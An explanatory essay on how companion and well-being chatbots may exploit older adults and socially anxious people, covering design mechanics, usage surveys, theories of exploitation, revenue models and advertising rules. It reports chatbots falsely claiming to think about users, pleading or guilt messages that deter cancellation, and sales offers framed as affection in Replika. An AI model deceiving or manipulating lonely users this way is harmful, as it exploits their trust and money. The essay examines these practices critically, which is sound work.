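# Exploitation Risks of Emotionally Responsive Chatbots for Older Adults and People with Social Anxiety

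## What are emotionally responsive chatbots, and who uses them?

An emotionally responsive chatbot is a conversational AI system that reacts to a user's feelings and simulates care. The term covers companion chatbots, offered or used as a continuing friend, partner or confidant. It also covers well-being chatbots, offered to improve mood or mental health, usually without approval as a medical device. People can talk to these chatbots at any hour about almost anything. Many of the products make more money when users stay longer, confide more or keep paying.

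Two groups of adults have particular reasons to want a chatbot that responds to their emotions. Older adults, meaning people aged about 60 or 65 and over, may have outlived a partner or most of their friends. People with social anxiety, a persistent fear of being judged by others, may find a machine easier to talk to than a colleague. A company can meet that desire or exploit it, and one product may do both. Telling the difference takes some knowledge of how the products work and who uses them.

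People responded socially to computers long before computers could converse well. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a simple program that asked users questions. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, though she knew that no person was answering. In the 1990s, experimenters studying "Computers as Social Actors" found that users treated two voices from one machine as two individuals, and one voice on two machines as a single individual, even though they knew these were computers.

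### How software produces the impression of care

Present-day chatbots run on large language models, programs trained on enormous quantities of text to continue a passage with the words likely to come next. Developers then train the models further to follow instructions and produce replies that human raters prefer. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of 58 sources, that this extra training can amplify supportive and deferential language. On its own, a language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next and generates nothing until it receives text. Much of what users experience as a companion comes from the software that a company builds around the model.

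One part of that software is the persona, a written description placed before each conversation and hidden from the user. It gives the chatbot a name, a temperament, a way of speaking and perhaps a backstory, and the model continues the text in character. A voice or an animated face may go with it. Another part, the memory, selects facts from past conversations, stores them as short notes and adds the relevant ones to the hidden text the next time the user writes. Finally, a scheduler can start a conversation by instructing the model to write a greeting at a set hour or after a certain number of days without a message from the user. The greeting arrives on the user's phone like a text from a friend.

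This invented example shows how these features work together. Ruth is 74 and lives alone, and her chatbot plays a kindly man called Sam. On Monday evening she tells it that she has an eye operation on Thursday, and that her late husband, Tom, always drove her to the hospital. At eight on Thursday morning the chatbot sends her a message: "Morning, Ruth. I've been thinking about you. It's the eye today, isn't it?" She types that she hardly slept. The chatbot replies, "Of course you didn't, and it must be hard to go without Tom. Tell me how it went as soon as you're home?"

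The claim to have been thinking about Ruth was false, but the rest of the message was accurate, apt and quite possibly comforting. On Monday night, the memory software had saved a note along the lines of "eye operation Thursday; husband Tom, deceased, used to drive her". On Thursday, the scheduler matched the date and sent the model the note, Sam's description and an instruction to greet her warmly. The mention of Tom came from the note, and the remark about sleep came from the model's training on text in which people console one another. Everything Ruth takes as a sign of care (he remembered, he wrote first, he understood) has a mechanical source that a company can strengthen or weaken, and the closing request gives her a reason to come back that afternoon.

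There is some evidence that these cues affect users. Li and colleagues report that lonely users who felt better after talking to a chatbot described it as attentive. These users said it asked follow-up questions and referred to things they had told it before, which made them feel recognised. Li and colleagues also cite experiments which found that changing only the style of empathy in a chatbot's replies can affect how supported users feel, how much they engage and how much they trust it.

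### Four kinds of product

Companion apps offer a relationship with a chatbot as their main product. Replika gives each user a personal companion that remembers earlier conversations. Users can choose a relationship mode and add an avatar and voice. Character.AI offers a large range of characters, many written by other users, and combines companionship with role-play and entertainment.

Well-being apps such as Wysa and Flourish have a narrower purpose. Wysa, which appears as a cartoon penguin, leads users through short exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that aims to change habits of thought and action. Flourish offers coaching and activities for everyday well-being. Such apps can still resemble companion apps. Li and colleagues point out that the daily check-ins and affirming tone of Woebot, another therapy-based chatbot, overlap with companion design.

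A few companies build products specifically for older adults. The National Council on Aging (NCOA), in *Can AI Help Older Adults Age Well?*, describes ElliQ, a tabletop device that gives medication reminders, guides exercise routines, offers memory games and places calls to family. New York State's Office for the Aging has distributed more than 800 ElliQ devices, according to The News International's *Why more retirees are turning to AI chatbots than ever* (2026). Another product, Meela, is a conversational companion. Marvin, an 83-year-old resident of a senior living facility in the Bronx, talks to it three times a week about sports, music and his memories of the 1950s and 1960s. Its developers have programmed it to steer residents towards the facility's activities and other people.

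Making a companion chatbot seem more human may not make older adults more willing to use it. Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design had 140 people aged 60 to 89, all living independently, talk to Ami Chat, a voice chatbot with large buttons and a cartoon figure of a friendly local woman. They then asked participants whether they would use such a chatbot in daily life. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *研究发现：老年群体更看重AI陪伴聊天机器人的真实感* (2026) that practical factors such as ease of use and health explained 26% of the variation in willingness. Three social measures explained a further 27%. Participants were more willing to use the chatbot the more genuine it seemed and the more closely the exchange resembled a chat with a friend. The third measure was how human the chatbot seemed, and once the researchers allowed for the resemblance to a chat with a friend, participants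 who found the chatbot more human were less willing to use it. The study measured intentions after a trial of one prototype, so it cannot show what people would do after six months with a commercial product.

The last kind is general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Their makers present them mainly as tools, but people also use them as companions, sometimes without planning to. Li and colleagues describe users who begin with practical questions and gradually start sharing their feelings. Some users also write their own persona for the chatbot. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a poll by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 19% of Americans who used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes had named their chatbot, and 16% had customised its personality.

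### Loneliness, isolation and social anxiety

Much of the case for these products concerns loneliness, which people often confuse with being alone. *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (World Health Organization [WHO], 2025) describes loneliness as the painful feeling that arises from a gap between the social connections a person wants and those they have. Social isolation is the objective lack of connections. A person can therefore be lonely at a crowded family table or content with one close friend.

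Older adults are on average less lonely than the rest of the population. WHO's *Reducing social isolation and loneliness among older people* puts loneliness at around 16% of people worldwide and 11.8% of older people, and WHO gives 17% to 21% for those aged 13 to 29. But up to one in three older adults are socially isolated. In Singapore, according to estimates cited by IT之家, 17% to 47% of people aged 60 and over are socially isolated, yet only about 8% feel lonely. Local figures can also differ widely from the world average. *Social anxiety and loneliness among older adults* cites a Chinese survey from 2008–2009 in which a third of older respondents felt lonely. Such large gaps probably reflect differences in the questions as well as in the countries, which is a reason for caution when a company or charity quotes a single number for "the loneliness epidemic" among the old.

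Social anxiety ranges from mild unease at parties to a disabling condition. Clinicians diagnose social anxiety disorder when a person persistently fears situations in which strangers or onlookers may scrutinise them, and expects to do something humiliating. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), in *Social Anxiety Disorder*, estimates that 7.1% of US adults had the disorder in the past year and that 12.1% have it at some point in their lives. The past-year rate falls from 9.1% at ages 18 to 29 to 3.1% at 60 and over. These figures are old, drawn from face-to-face interviews with 9,282 English speakers in 2001–2003. The survey excluded people living in institutions, including nursing homes. Social anxiety that falls short of the diagnosis is even harder to count because it has no agreed cut-off.

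Older adults and people with social anxiety are both varied groups. Older adults include 66-year-olds who run businesses and 90-year-olds with dementia. Among people with social anxiety disorder, NIMH classes 31.3% as mildly impaired and 29.9% as seriously impaired. Some people belong to both groups. *Social anxiety and loneliness among older adults* describes how socially anxious people may avoid company to escape criticism, while failing health and the loss of social roles can shrink an older person's social circle. Someone who faces both problems may find it easiest to talk to a chatbot.

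### How many people use chatbots for company

The News International cites research by AARP, a US membership organisation for people over 50, showing that use of generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content on request) among Americans aged 50 and over rose from 9% in 2023 to 30% in 2025. AARP itself gives 18% for 2024. The 30% includes any use of generative AI, and only 19% of over-50s in the same 2025 survey used platforms such as ChatGPT or Copilot. AARP also found that 47% of people in their fifties know about and use AI and AI chatbots, compared with 25% of those over 70.

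Use for companionship is much rarer. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) offers the clearest comparison because its February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults included separate questions about each purpose.

| Age | Use chatbots at all | Use them daily | For emotional support or advice | For companionship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 20% | 7% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 13% | 6% |
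| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 4% | 2% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 2% | 1% |

Chatbot use among people aged 65 and over had nearly doubled from 12% in 2024, though the wording of the question changed slightly between surveys. Low overall use does not fully explain the low figures on the right of the table, because among people who use chatbots, only about one in eleven of those aged 65 and over go to them for emotional support or advice, compared with roughly three in ten of those under 30. The smallest percentages may be unreliable, since 1% of the older respondents in a survey of this size may be little more than a dozen people.

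Three months later, the Imagining the Digital Future Center reported far higher numbers. It classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users", including 17% of those aged 50 to 64 and 14% of those aged 65 and over. Much of the difference comes from its definition, which included anyone who had used a language model to amuse themselves in the past six months. In this group, 66% had done so, while 20% had turned to AI when lonely. That 20% is about 5% of adult internet users, close to the 4% of all adults who use chatbots for companionship in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. For older adults, 14% is therefore a fair estimate of social or playful use in a very broad sense, but it doesn't reliably show how many have a chatbot as a companion.

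Both polls suggest that this use happens mostly on general-purpose chatbots rather than companion apps. Among the people the Imagining the Digital Future Center counted as companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI. Pew Research Center found that 19% of all Americans aged 65 and over used ChatGPT and 1% used Character.AI. A study or law that dealt only with companion apps would probably miss most of the older adults who confide in a chatbot. Even small percentages may represent many people, because the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 700 million people worldwide were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026.

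Older adults could still come to use emotionally responsive chatbots as much as younger people do, but their stated interest suggests slow growth. In AARP's *Navigating the World of AI* (2026), 38% of adults over 50 expressed interest in AI for emotional support, compared with 74% for translation and 71% for safety monitoring.

None of these polls breaks down its results by social anxiety, so there is no comparable count for people who have it. Two findings weakly suggest a link between social anxiety and chatbot use. Social anxiety disorder is most common among young adults, who are also the heaviest users of chatbots for emotional support. The Imagining the Digital Future Center also found that 39% of companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people, though many people without social anxiety keep secrets too. Neither finding can replace a survey that measures social anxiety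 and chatbot use in the same respondents.

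## When does serving a vulnerable user become exploitation?

A company that sells conversation to lonely people earns money from their loneliness, much as a surgeon earns money from illness. Few people would say that a surgeon exploits her patients merely by charging them, so anyone who accuses a chatbot company of exploitation must mean more than that it profits from loneliness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the usual account, that to exploit people is to take unfair advantage of them by using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as unfair, since taking advantage of a weakness is not always wrong, as when a chess player attacks a hole in an opponent's defence.

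### Mutual benefit on unfair terms

Some exploitation plainly harms its victims, as slavery does. In his book *Exploitation* (1996), the political scientist Alan Wertheimer concentrated on harder cases, in which both sides agree to a deal and gain from it. For example, a hiker lost in the desert might pay a passer-by $1,000 for a bottle of water. The water saves her life, so both are better off than if they had never met. On most accounts he has still exploited her, because she is much worse off than if he had charged a fair price.

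The same reasoning applies to Ruth, the invented 74-year-old widow whose chatbot plays a kindly man called Sam. A study might show that she feels less lonely with Sam than she did without him, which would be good evidence that the service benefits her. The company could still take too much of her money, time or private information in return.

It is hard to say what makes a price unfair. Requiring an equal split of the gains gives an absurd answer in the desert case. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she keeps about 99.9% of the gain from the sale, which would mean she exploited the man who sold her the water. Wertheimer proposed that a fair price is what something would fetch in a competitive market where nobody lacks information or acts under undue pressure. But many fair prices reflect pressure. A man who forgot his lunch will pay more for a sandwich than he otherwise would, and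 the shop does not wrong him by selling it at that price.

A market test is hard to apply to companionship because there is no going rate for an hour with Sam. An older idea, from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, is easier to apply. Locke thought a merchant could fairly charge more for corn in a town close to famine, where the general price was high. But if anchors usually sold for £100, the merchant could not fairly charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 just because the captain would have to pay. By Locke's standard, a subscription that costs everyone $15 a month looks like ordinary trade. Offering Ruth extra time with Sam at midnight before her operation, at a price based on how frightened she sounded, would look like overcharging the captain.

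Most theorists of exploitation reject the "non-worseness claim", which holds that a deal that helps Ruth can't be morally worse than no deal. Some philosophers doubt that such deals can be seriously wrong, because the company had no duty to offer her a companion and nobody would have blamed it for staying out of the business. The 2012 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on exploitation discusses a shop that doubles the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 after a blizzard. The buyer has a complaint because the shopkeeper could have sold the shovel for $15, and the shopkeeper's choice to charge more leaves the buyer worse off. The non-worseness claim is more persuasive as an objection to remedies, since a rule that drives the shop out of business leaves the buyer with no shovel.

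### Lying, manipulation and ordinary profit

The shopkeeper who charges $30 deceives no one, so exploitation does not require deception. People also often lie without gaining anything, so not all deception is exploitation. Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys accounts based on trickery, on pressure such as nagging or guilt, and on playing on a person's weakness. Manipulation isn't always exploitation either, because a manipulator may act for the other person's good. If a man used guilt to stop a friend from returning to an abusive partner, he would not be exploiting her, though many people would think he had done something slightly wrong for a very good reason.

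In the eight o'clock message to Ruth, "I've been thinking about you" was false, so it may have deceived her. The request to hear from her as soon as she got home put some friendly pressure on her, which might count as manipulation if the company designed it to play on her loneliness. Neither sentence is exploitation unless the company gains from it unfairly, and a hospital charity could send the same message without any such gain.

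A company may never have chosen those sentences. Software that tries many versions of a message and keeps whichever holds users longest could arrive at tactics that most people would call manipulative in a human, such as pleading with users who try to leave. Philosophers disagree about whether software can manipulate without intending to. Under Benjamin Ferguson's useful standard for exploitation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the exploiter gains unfairly and believes, or ought to have believed, that the gain wrongs the other person. A company that never asked why its lonely users stayed so long could meet the "ought to have believed" condition.

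Profiting from someone's misfortune is not wrong in itself. A builder who charges the normal rate to restore a house after arson gains from a crime, but he does not exploit the owner. Some chatbot companies may likewise profit from serving vulnerable users without exploiting them.

### Vulnerable to what, and to whom?

*Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) reports that writers often define vulnerability as a raised risk of harm, a reduced ability to protect oneself, or both. These definitions leave out the source of the danger. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, quoted in *The Vulnerability Principle*, argues that people are always vulnerable to particular agents and particular threats. A socially anxious accountant may bargain hard over insurance and still be easily exploited by anyone who threatens to withdraw the one conversation in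 which he feels safe. In *Protecting the Vulnerable*, Goodin also argues that we have duties to people who are vulnerable to our choices, whether or not we have promised them anything. On this view, a company's duties to Ruth go beyond its terms of service.

Goodin lists four conditions under which one person can exploit another's dependence. The relationship is unequal, the weaker party needs something, she depends on one particular supplier for it, and that supplier can grant or withhold it at will. When Ruth first downloads the app, the third condition probably does not hold, because she could as easily download another. After a year of telling Sam about Tom, all four may hold. No competitor offers Sam, and the company can change his personality, raise his price or shut him down. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*,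 call such weaknesses "emergent vulnerabilities" because they arise through continued use and nobody can fully specify them beforehand, so a check on new customers would miss them.

Marcum (2026), in *AI Robots are Coming for your Children*, calls older adults a vulnerable population, but much of his case concerns people with dementia, who may be unable to understand that they are talking to a machine. His argument strongly supports protecting people with dementia but only weakly supports restricting everyone over 65. Research ethics has had the same dispute. According to *Enriching the concept of vulnerability in research ethics*, critics found that lists of vulnerable groups rested on doubtful assumptions about their members and gave researchers little guidance, and scholars now favour examining the types and sources of vulnerability instead. Group labels are still practical, especially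 for lawmakers, because age is easier to verify than circumstances such as bereavement.

### The argument that robot companionship is deception

Even a free companion might wrong its users if it comforted them only by fooling them. *In the hands of machines?* (2006), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow, argues that robot companions for older people do this. In their view, the robots of the time could not hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. Chatbots can now do so, and Robert Sparrow acknowledged in a later paper, *Robots in aged care*, that pessimism about what robots will be able to do may be mistaken. The moral argument becomes more pressing as the imitation becomes more convincing.

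The Sparrows argue that a machine cannot be a friend or feel concern, and can at most imitate them, partly because comforting someone who is ill or grieving means responding as a creature that can also suffer and die. People who feel cared for by a machine must therefore be mistaken. Most people want to be loved, and would not settle for believing that they were. The Sparrows cite the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives its user a convincing illusion of a better life. Most of us would refuse to exchange our real lives for it, which suggests that we care how the world is as well as how it feels. The Sparrows conclude that false comfort makes people happier without making them better off, and that those who set out to provide it treat older people as objects to be managed, however kind their motives.

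The Sparrows also make an economic argument that does not depend on deception. Staff accounted for 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes, so the Sparrows expected managers to replace workers with robots, whatever the designers intended. Replacing cleaners could isolate some residents, because the cleaner provides much of their human contact each week.

### Fiction, comfort and the right to choose

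One reply to the charge of deception is that many users know they are talking to a machine. Teo and colleagues point out that people already immerse themselves in films, games and novels. The Sparrows accept that someone might enjoy a robot without illusions, but they compare this to having an interesting view from the window, which is pleasant but no substitute for company. Knowledge also may not protect users completely. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that people who know an interlocutor is a computer may still respond as though it had a human-like mind. Weizenbaum's secretary, who wanted privacy with ELIZA, is an early example.

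People can, however, respond emotionally to a character without being deceived by it, as they do when they cry at films they know are fiction. The response becomes a problem when it starts to govern decisions about money, time or whom to trust. Unlike a novel, a chatbot can message a user on the morning of her operation and change what it says to keep her engaged. The comparison with fiction therefore holds for a user who can stop using the chatbot and who makes her decisions knowing what it is, but not for someone with dementia who cannot keep that fact in mind.

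Others reply that comfort is valuable whatever its source. The Sparrows partly concede this, since they think it is better, other things being equal, for people to be happy than sad. Nozick's machine shows that people want more than pleasant experiences, but not that pleasant experiences are worthless. Entering the machine also means giving up a whole life, whereas Ruth gives up twenty minutes. If talking to Sam lets her sleep before surgery, that is a real benefit. Her comfort also need not rest entirely on a mistake. Lonely users have credited their relief to follow-up questions and remembered details, which the chatbot really does produce. The Sparrows' claim that comfort depends on delusion is partly psychological, and they offer no experiment to support it.

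The remaining objection is that refusing older people a comfort that younger adults may choose freely is paternalistic, and perhaps ageist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related worry, that experts can dismiss ordinary people's choices by calling them the product of manipulation. The Sparrows, who share some of this concern, complain that society treats older people as a problem to be solved. They propose a deliberative poll, in which a representative group of older people would question experts at length before voting on robot care. They insist that the choice must include better-funded human care, because a society could provide more than "a robot or nobody".

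They are right about a government setting its budget. But "Sam or nobody" may accurately describe Ruth's position at eight on Thursday morning, and a majority vote by other pensioners is a poor reason to take Sam away from her. Their prediction that such a poll would reject most uses of care robots is also untested. Marcum cites a study in which 69% of older adults were uncomfortable with being allowed to believe that an artificial companion was human. These respondents were objecting to deception, and could without contradiction welcome a companion that was clearly presented as a machine.

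The paternalism objection is therefore strongest against bans and much weaker against rules for sellers, because forbidding a company to lie to Ruth takes no worthwhile choice away from her. There is also a case for what philosophers call soft paternalism, which means intervening on behalf of people who lack relevant information. Ruth may know that Sam is better than silence but not that the company could have offered Sam on fairer terms.

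### Four questions to ask of a chatbot

These arguments suggest a test that applies to any emotionally responsive chatbot:

1. Does the provider gain from the user's weakness, for instance by earning more while it lasts?
2. Does the design act on that weakness, by detecting it, timing messages to it or deepening it?
3. Would the user object if she understood how the service worked and how it made money?
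4. Does the service leave her worse off than she would be without it, or treat her unfairly compared with what the provider could reasonably have offered?

Exploitation requires a yes to the first and last questions. The other two help show whether the terms are unfair when there is no market price for comparison. A provider that gains from a weakness but treats its users fairly is making an ordinary profit. A design that acts on a weakness without any unfair gain may be manipulative, or it may be good care.

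Daniel, an invented 29-year-old, is convinced that his colleagues find him ridiculous. One Friday he makes an excuse and misses a leaving party. That evening his chatbot sends a message: "How was today? I'm around if you want to talk." The service charges 10 cents a minute. Daniel's chats run longest after he has avoided people, so the software has learned to send the message on those evenings. He talks for 50 minutes and pays $5.

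Now suppose the city's health department pays the provider for each week in which Daniel spends time with someone face to face. The software picks the same evening and sends the same message. After ten minutes, the chatbot suggests that he ask one colleague to lunch on Monday.

Both designs act on Daniel's anxiety, so the second question does not distinguish them. The first question does, because the per-minute provider earns more when he misses parties, while the other provider earns nothing until he sees somebody. Daniel would probably object if he learned that the per-minute provider messaged him after he missed a party because the conversations he had then lasted longest. He would probably mind the lunch scheme less, though he might resent finding out about the fee by accident.

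Daniel may well feel better on Friday night than if nobody had written to him, so the per-minute service may not leave him worse off than no service would. But a provider that let him go after ten minutes would have charged him $1, and he might have used the rest of the evening to write to a colleague. If the company prolonged the conversation only to collect the other $4, it exploited him, even if he went to bed comforted.

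Paying a provider when Daniel meets people does not guarantee that it will treat him fairly either. It could nag him into a crowded party, collect its fee and leave him more afraid than before. A per-minute service would be quite ordinary if it ended conversations once he had said what he wanted to say and ignored which evenings he stayed at home.

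## How do companies make money from emotional conversation?

Daniel's invented chatbot charged him 10 cents a minute, so the company behind it had an obvious incentive to keep him talking. Real companies more often charge a monthly fee, sell extras inside the app, show advertisements or have an institution pay for the user. They may also profit from what users have confided. Companies earn more from longer conversations under only some of these arrangements.

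### What a subscriber is worth

In 2023, Character.AI introduced a subscription at $9.99 a month, and Replika's paid version cost about $70 a year. With a flat fee, the company's revenue from each subscriber depends on how long they stay subscribed, not on how much they talk.

Businesses put a number on this with customer lifetime value, the total they can expect to earn from one customer before she leaves. It depends on the monthly margin, *m*, which is what remains of her payment after the cost of serving her, and on monthly churn, *c*, the share of customers who leave each month. She pays in the first month, has a probability of 1 − *c* of paying in the second, (1 − *c*)² of paying in the third, and so on. The expected total is

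*m* + *m*(1 − *c*) + *m*(1 − *c*)² + … = *m* / *c*

With a monthly margin of $10 and monthly churn of 10%, a customer is worth $10 / 0.10 = $100. If the company cuts churn to 8%, the customer is worth $125. That requires keeping only two more customers in every hundred each month, while the company would have to raise its margin by a quarter to get the same gain. The formula assumes that churn never changes. In practice, new subscribers tend to leave faster than old ones, so an accurate estimate would need a more complex formula, but keeping people longer would still increase a customer's value.

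A company loses the same revenue whether a subscriber cancels because he no longer needs the chatbot or because the app keeps crashing. If Daniel starts seeing colleagues at weekends and cancels because he no longer needs a chatbot on Friday nights, that is a success for him, but the company still loses $10 a month. It can reduce cancellations by fixing crashes, but also by hiding the cancel button or having the character tell him how much it will miss him. If one sad message delays his departure by three months, it earns the company $30 and costs almost nothing to send, whether a person wrote it or software trained to increase engagement produced it.

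But computing costs rise with every conversation, as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out. Suppose the chattier companion that cuts churn to 8% also adds $2 a month in computing costs. The margin falls to $8, the customer is worth $8 / 0.08 = $100, and the company has gained nothing. On a flat fee, the most profitable customer pays every month and seldom writes, but people who seldom write probably cancel sooner.

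Character.AI's revenue did not cover its computing costs in 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news outlet 404 Media took from a court declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. The company spent $10 million a month on computing that year, but its subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month, and its total revenue peaked at $5.3 million. An extra hour of a lonely person's time therefore probably lost the company money on average. A company can still have reasons to build a devoted audience at a loss if it hopes to find cheaper computing, sell advertisements or sell itself, and Character.AI eventually tried all three.

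### Purchases inside the conversation

Subscribers pay a fee once a month, but users who buy virtual gifts or pictures can pay many times in that period. Character.AI added in-app purchases in early 2026. Figueroa, a legal scholar, mentions a woman who discovered that her husband had spent $10,000 on such purchases for a virtual girlfriend. This single anonymous case shows that very large spending is possible, but not how common it is.

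The chatbot can also promote paid subscriptions during a conversation. Figueroa describes a test of Replika that the researcher Claire Boine published in 2023. Three minutes and sixteen messages after she downloaded the app, her companion told her that it missed her and offered to send a selfie. The app then showed a blurred, sexually suggestive picture and invited her to subscribe to see it clearly. Boine had set the app to friendship mode, which should have excluded such material. This was one person's experience of one version of the app, but it is a clear example of a sales prompt written as affection.

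A January 2025 complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, described similar prompts. Three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the FTC to investigate Replika's maker, Luka. They alleged that the app offered paid upgrades during emotionally or sexually charged conversations, and that its companions sent intimate messages early on to make users dependent. They also alleged that Luka used misleading testimonials and misrepresented research on the app's benefits.

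These are allegations, and filing such a complaint is only a request for the FTC to act. The agency did not include Luka when it ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they tested and made money from companion chatbots. Italy's data protection authority fined Luka that year, but on privacy grounds. Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had argued in a 2024 TED talk that developers should build AI companions for human flourishing rather than engagement. She was speaking about general principles before the complaint was filed, so she didn't address its specific charges. Records of when Replika showed its upgrade offers, and to whom, would be much better evidence of whether the charges are true.

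### Lawsuits, reputation and institutional buyers

Companies also have reasons to treat users well, since customers who feel tricked may warn others and those who are harmed may sue. In January 2026, Character.AI agreed in principle to settle with the mother of a Florida teenager who had killed himself after intense exchanges with one of its chatbots. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the bankruptcy court that legal costs had contributed to its failure, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

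The threat of a lawsuit probably does less to prevent small losses than large ones. Figueroa expects courts to concentrate on catastrophic injuries and overlook commercial harms spread across many people. An 80-year-old who pays $15 a month for two years longer than she meant to has lost $360. Few lawyers would take her case, and she may never think she was wronged.

Many older adults don't pay for the product they use because somebody else has chosen and bought it for them, as with New York State's ElliQ devices. Wysa sells its chatbot to employers, insurers and health services. The company then has to satisfy an official or a manager, and could lose hundreds of users at once if it loses one contract. This often helps the user, because an agency can compare suppliers, ask for evidence that people have become less lonely and write privacy terms into the contract. Ruth could do none of this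 on her own. An agency may also be happy for the chatbot to send people elsewhere, as Meela does, whereas a company that depended on residents' individual subscriptions would have less reason to.

But a buyer's interests can differ from a resident's. A care home may like a device because residents ring for staff less often, whether or not they are happier. An insurer might want to know which of its customers sound depressed. An agency that has to justify its spending may ask how many conversations each person had, which gives the supplier a reason to increase that number. A resident who dislikes the device also cannot cancel the contract. These problems are predictions from incentives, and a well-written contract could prevent most of them if the buyer asks for the right terms.

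### Advertising and the use of chats

Advertising, unlike a flat fee, gives a company a reason to prolong conversations, since each extra minute leaves room for another advertisement. Character.AI introduced in-app advertising in mid-2025. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's advertising revenue rose from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month in 13 months. Total monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, so advertising must have supplied at least about 47% of it in the month when ad sales peaked. The company was still losing at least $8 million a month.

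For older adults, the policies of general assistants matter more than those of companion apps, because far more of them use ChatGPT than any such app. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the United States, only for adults using ChatGPT's free version or cheapest paid plan. It said that the advertisements would be labelled, appear below the answer and not influence it. It also promised not to sell conversations to advertisers, and to keep advertisements away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. OpenAI may use the conversation to choose advertisements, though users can turn personalisation off.

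Meta places advertisements further from the conversation but gives users less choice. Since December 2025 it has used what people tell its AI assistant to select posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, except in a few places such as the European Union and the United Kingdom. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may later see advertisements for boots. Users can opt out only by not talking to the assistant. Meta said it would not base advertisements on conversations about health, religion, sexual orientation, politics and a few other sensitive subjects. Loneliness and bereavement were not on that list, although a widow's remark that her evenings are long may be more useful for targeting advertisements than her diagnosis.

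Both companies keep the advertisement separate from what the chatbot says. Paid recommendations within the conversation would be more troubling. For example, Ruth might tell Sam she slept badly, and Sam might warmly recommend a brand of herbal tea because the manufacturer paid for the mention. Figueroa found that companion apps had not yet fully adopted this kind of advertising, although general-purpose chatbots had begun to experiment with advertisements. He argues that lawmakers should act before conversational advertising becomes an established source of income.

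### Should a companion be allowed to sell?

Figueroa's account of what people expect of a conversation draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that each social setting has its own norms about who may learn what and for which purposes. A patient tells a doctor things that would be out of place in a shop. Users speak to a companion chatbot to be understood or reassured, and they expect its replies to serve that purpose. If some of those replies are paid promotions, users can no longer tell which kind of conversation they are in, even when everything they hear about the product is true.

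Most advertisers have to guess from someone's browsing that she is anxious, but a company that runs a companion chatbot also has her own account of it in plain text. Each resulting purchase may be small, and Figueroa accepts that its cost looks trivial beside the psychological and physical harms that make the news. He is concerned about the total cost, and about how selling to users changes a place where they confide.

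He finds support in existing consumer law, where the setting of a sales pitch can matter as well as its accuracy. A US statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, targets offers that another company makes just after a customer has paid, when she reasonably believes the transaction is over. In 1997 the FTC objected to the cartoon character Joe Camel because it presented cigarette advertising in the style of children's entertainment. In Europe, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats hiding a message's commercial purpose as misleading if this is likely to change what the average consumer decides to buy.

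Figueroa therefore proposes that legislators keep advertising out of the dialogue and out of anything attributed to the chatbot's persona. He notes that the companion chatbot laws in California and New York don't cover such advertising. Utah does limit advertising by mental-health chatbots. Until legislators act, he thinks the FTC and European consumer authorities could use their existing powers over unfair practices.

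The legal examples support a ban on disguised promotion better than they support a ban on all promotion in dialogue. If Sam said "this is an advertisement" before mentioning the tea, he would no longer be hiding a commercial purpose, and there would be much less to object to under the European directive. Figueroa gives some reason to doubt that a label would be enough, quoting the legal scholar Daniel Solove's view that AI can manipulate people who know it is a simulation. A frightened person could plausibly still buy from Sam after hearing the label because she doesn't want to disappoint him. An experiment comparing labelled and unlabelled recommendations from a familiar companion could test this.

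It's also hard to tell where relational talk begins, because people drift into it from practical questions. If Ruth asks for a taxi firm that will take her to hospital, a sponsored answer may be annoying but seems no worse than a sponsored search result. If she asks because Tom always used to drive her, the conversation is already about grief. A rule that applied only to "companions" would miss many conversations like this, and a rule for every chatbot would cover a lot of ordinary shopping advice. A narrower rule would ban paid promotion in the chatbot's own voice but allow labelled advertisements beside the conversation. Companies could then still fund free versions, which matter to people on small pensions.

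Even a complete ban on advertising would leave companies with an incentive to keep people subscribed. The message telling Ruth how much Sam will miss her if she cancels doesn't promote an outside product, but it may be worth more to the company than promoting the tea. A strict reading of the proposal might count that message as an advertisement for Sam himself. Figueroa would presumably welcome that reading, since he uses Boine's blurred selfie to illustrate the same mixing of intimacy and commerce, but legislators would need to state it explicitly.

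### The sale of Character.AI

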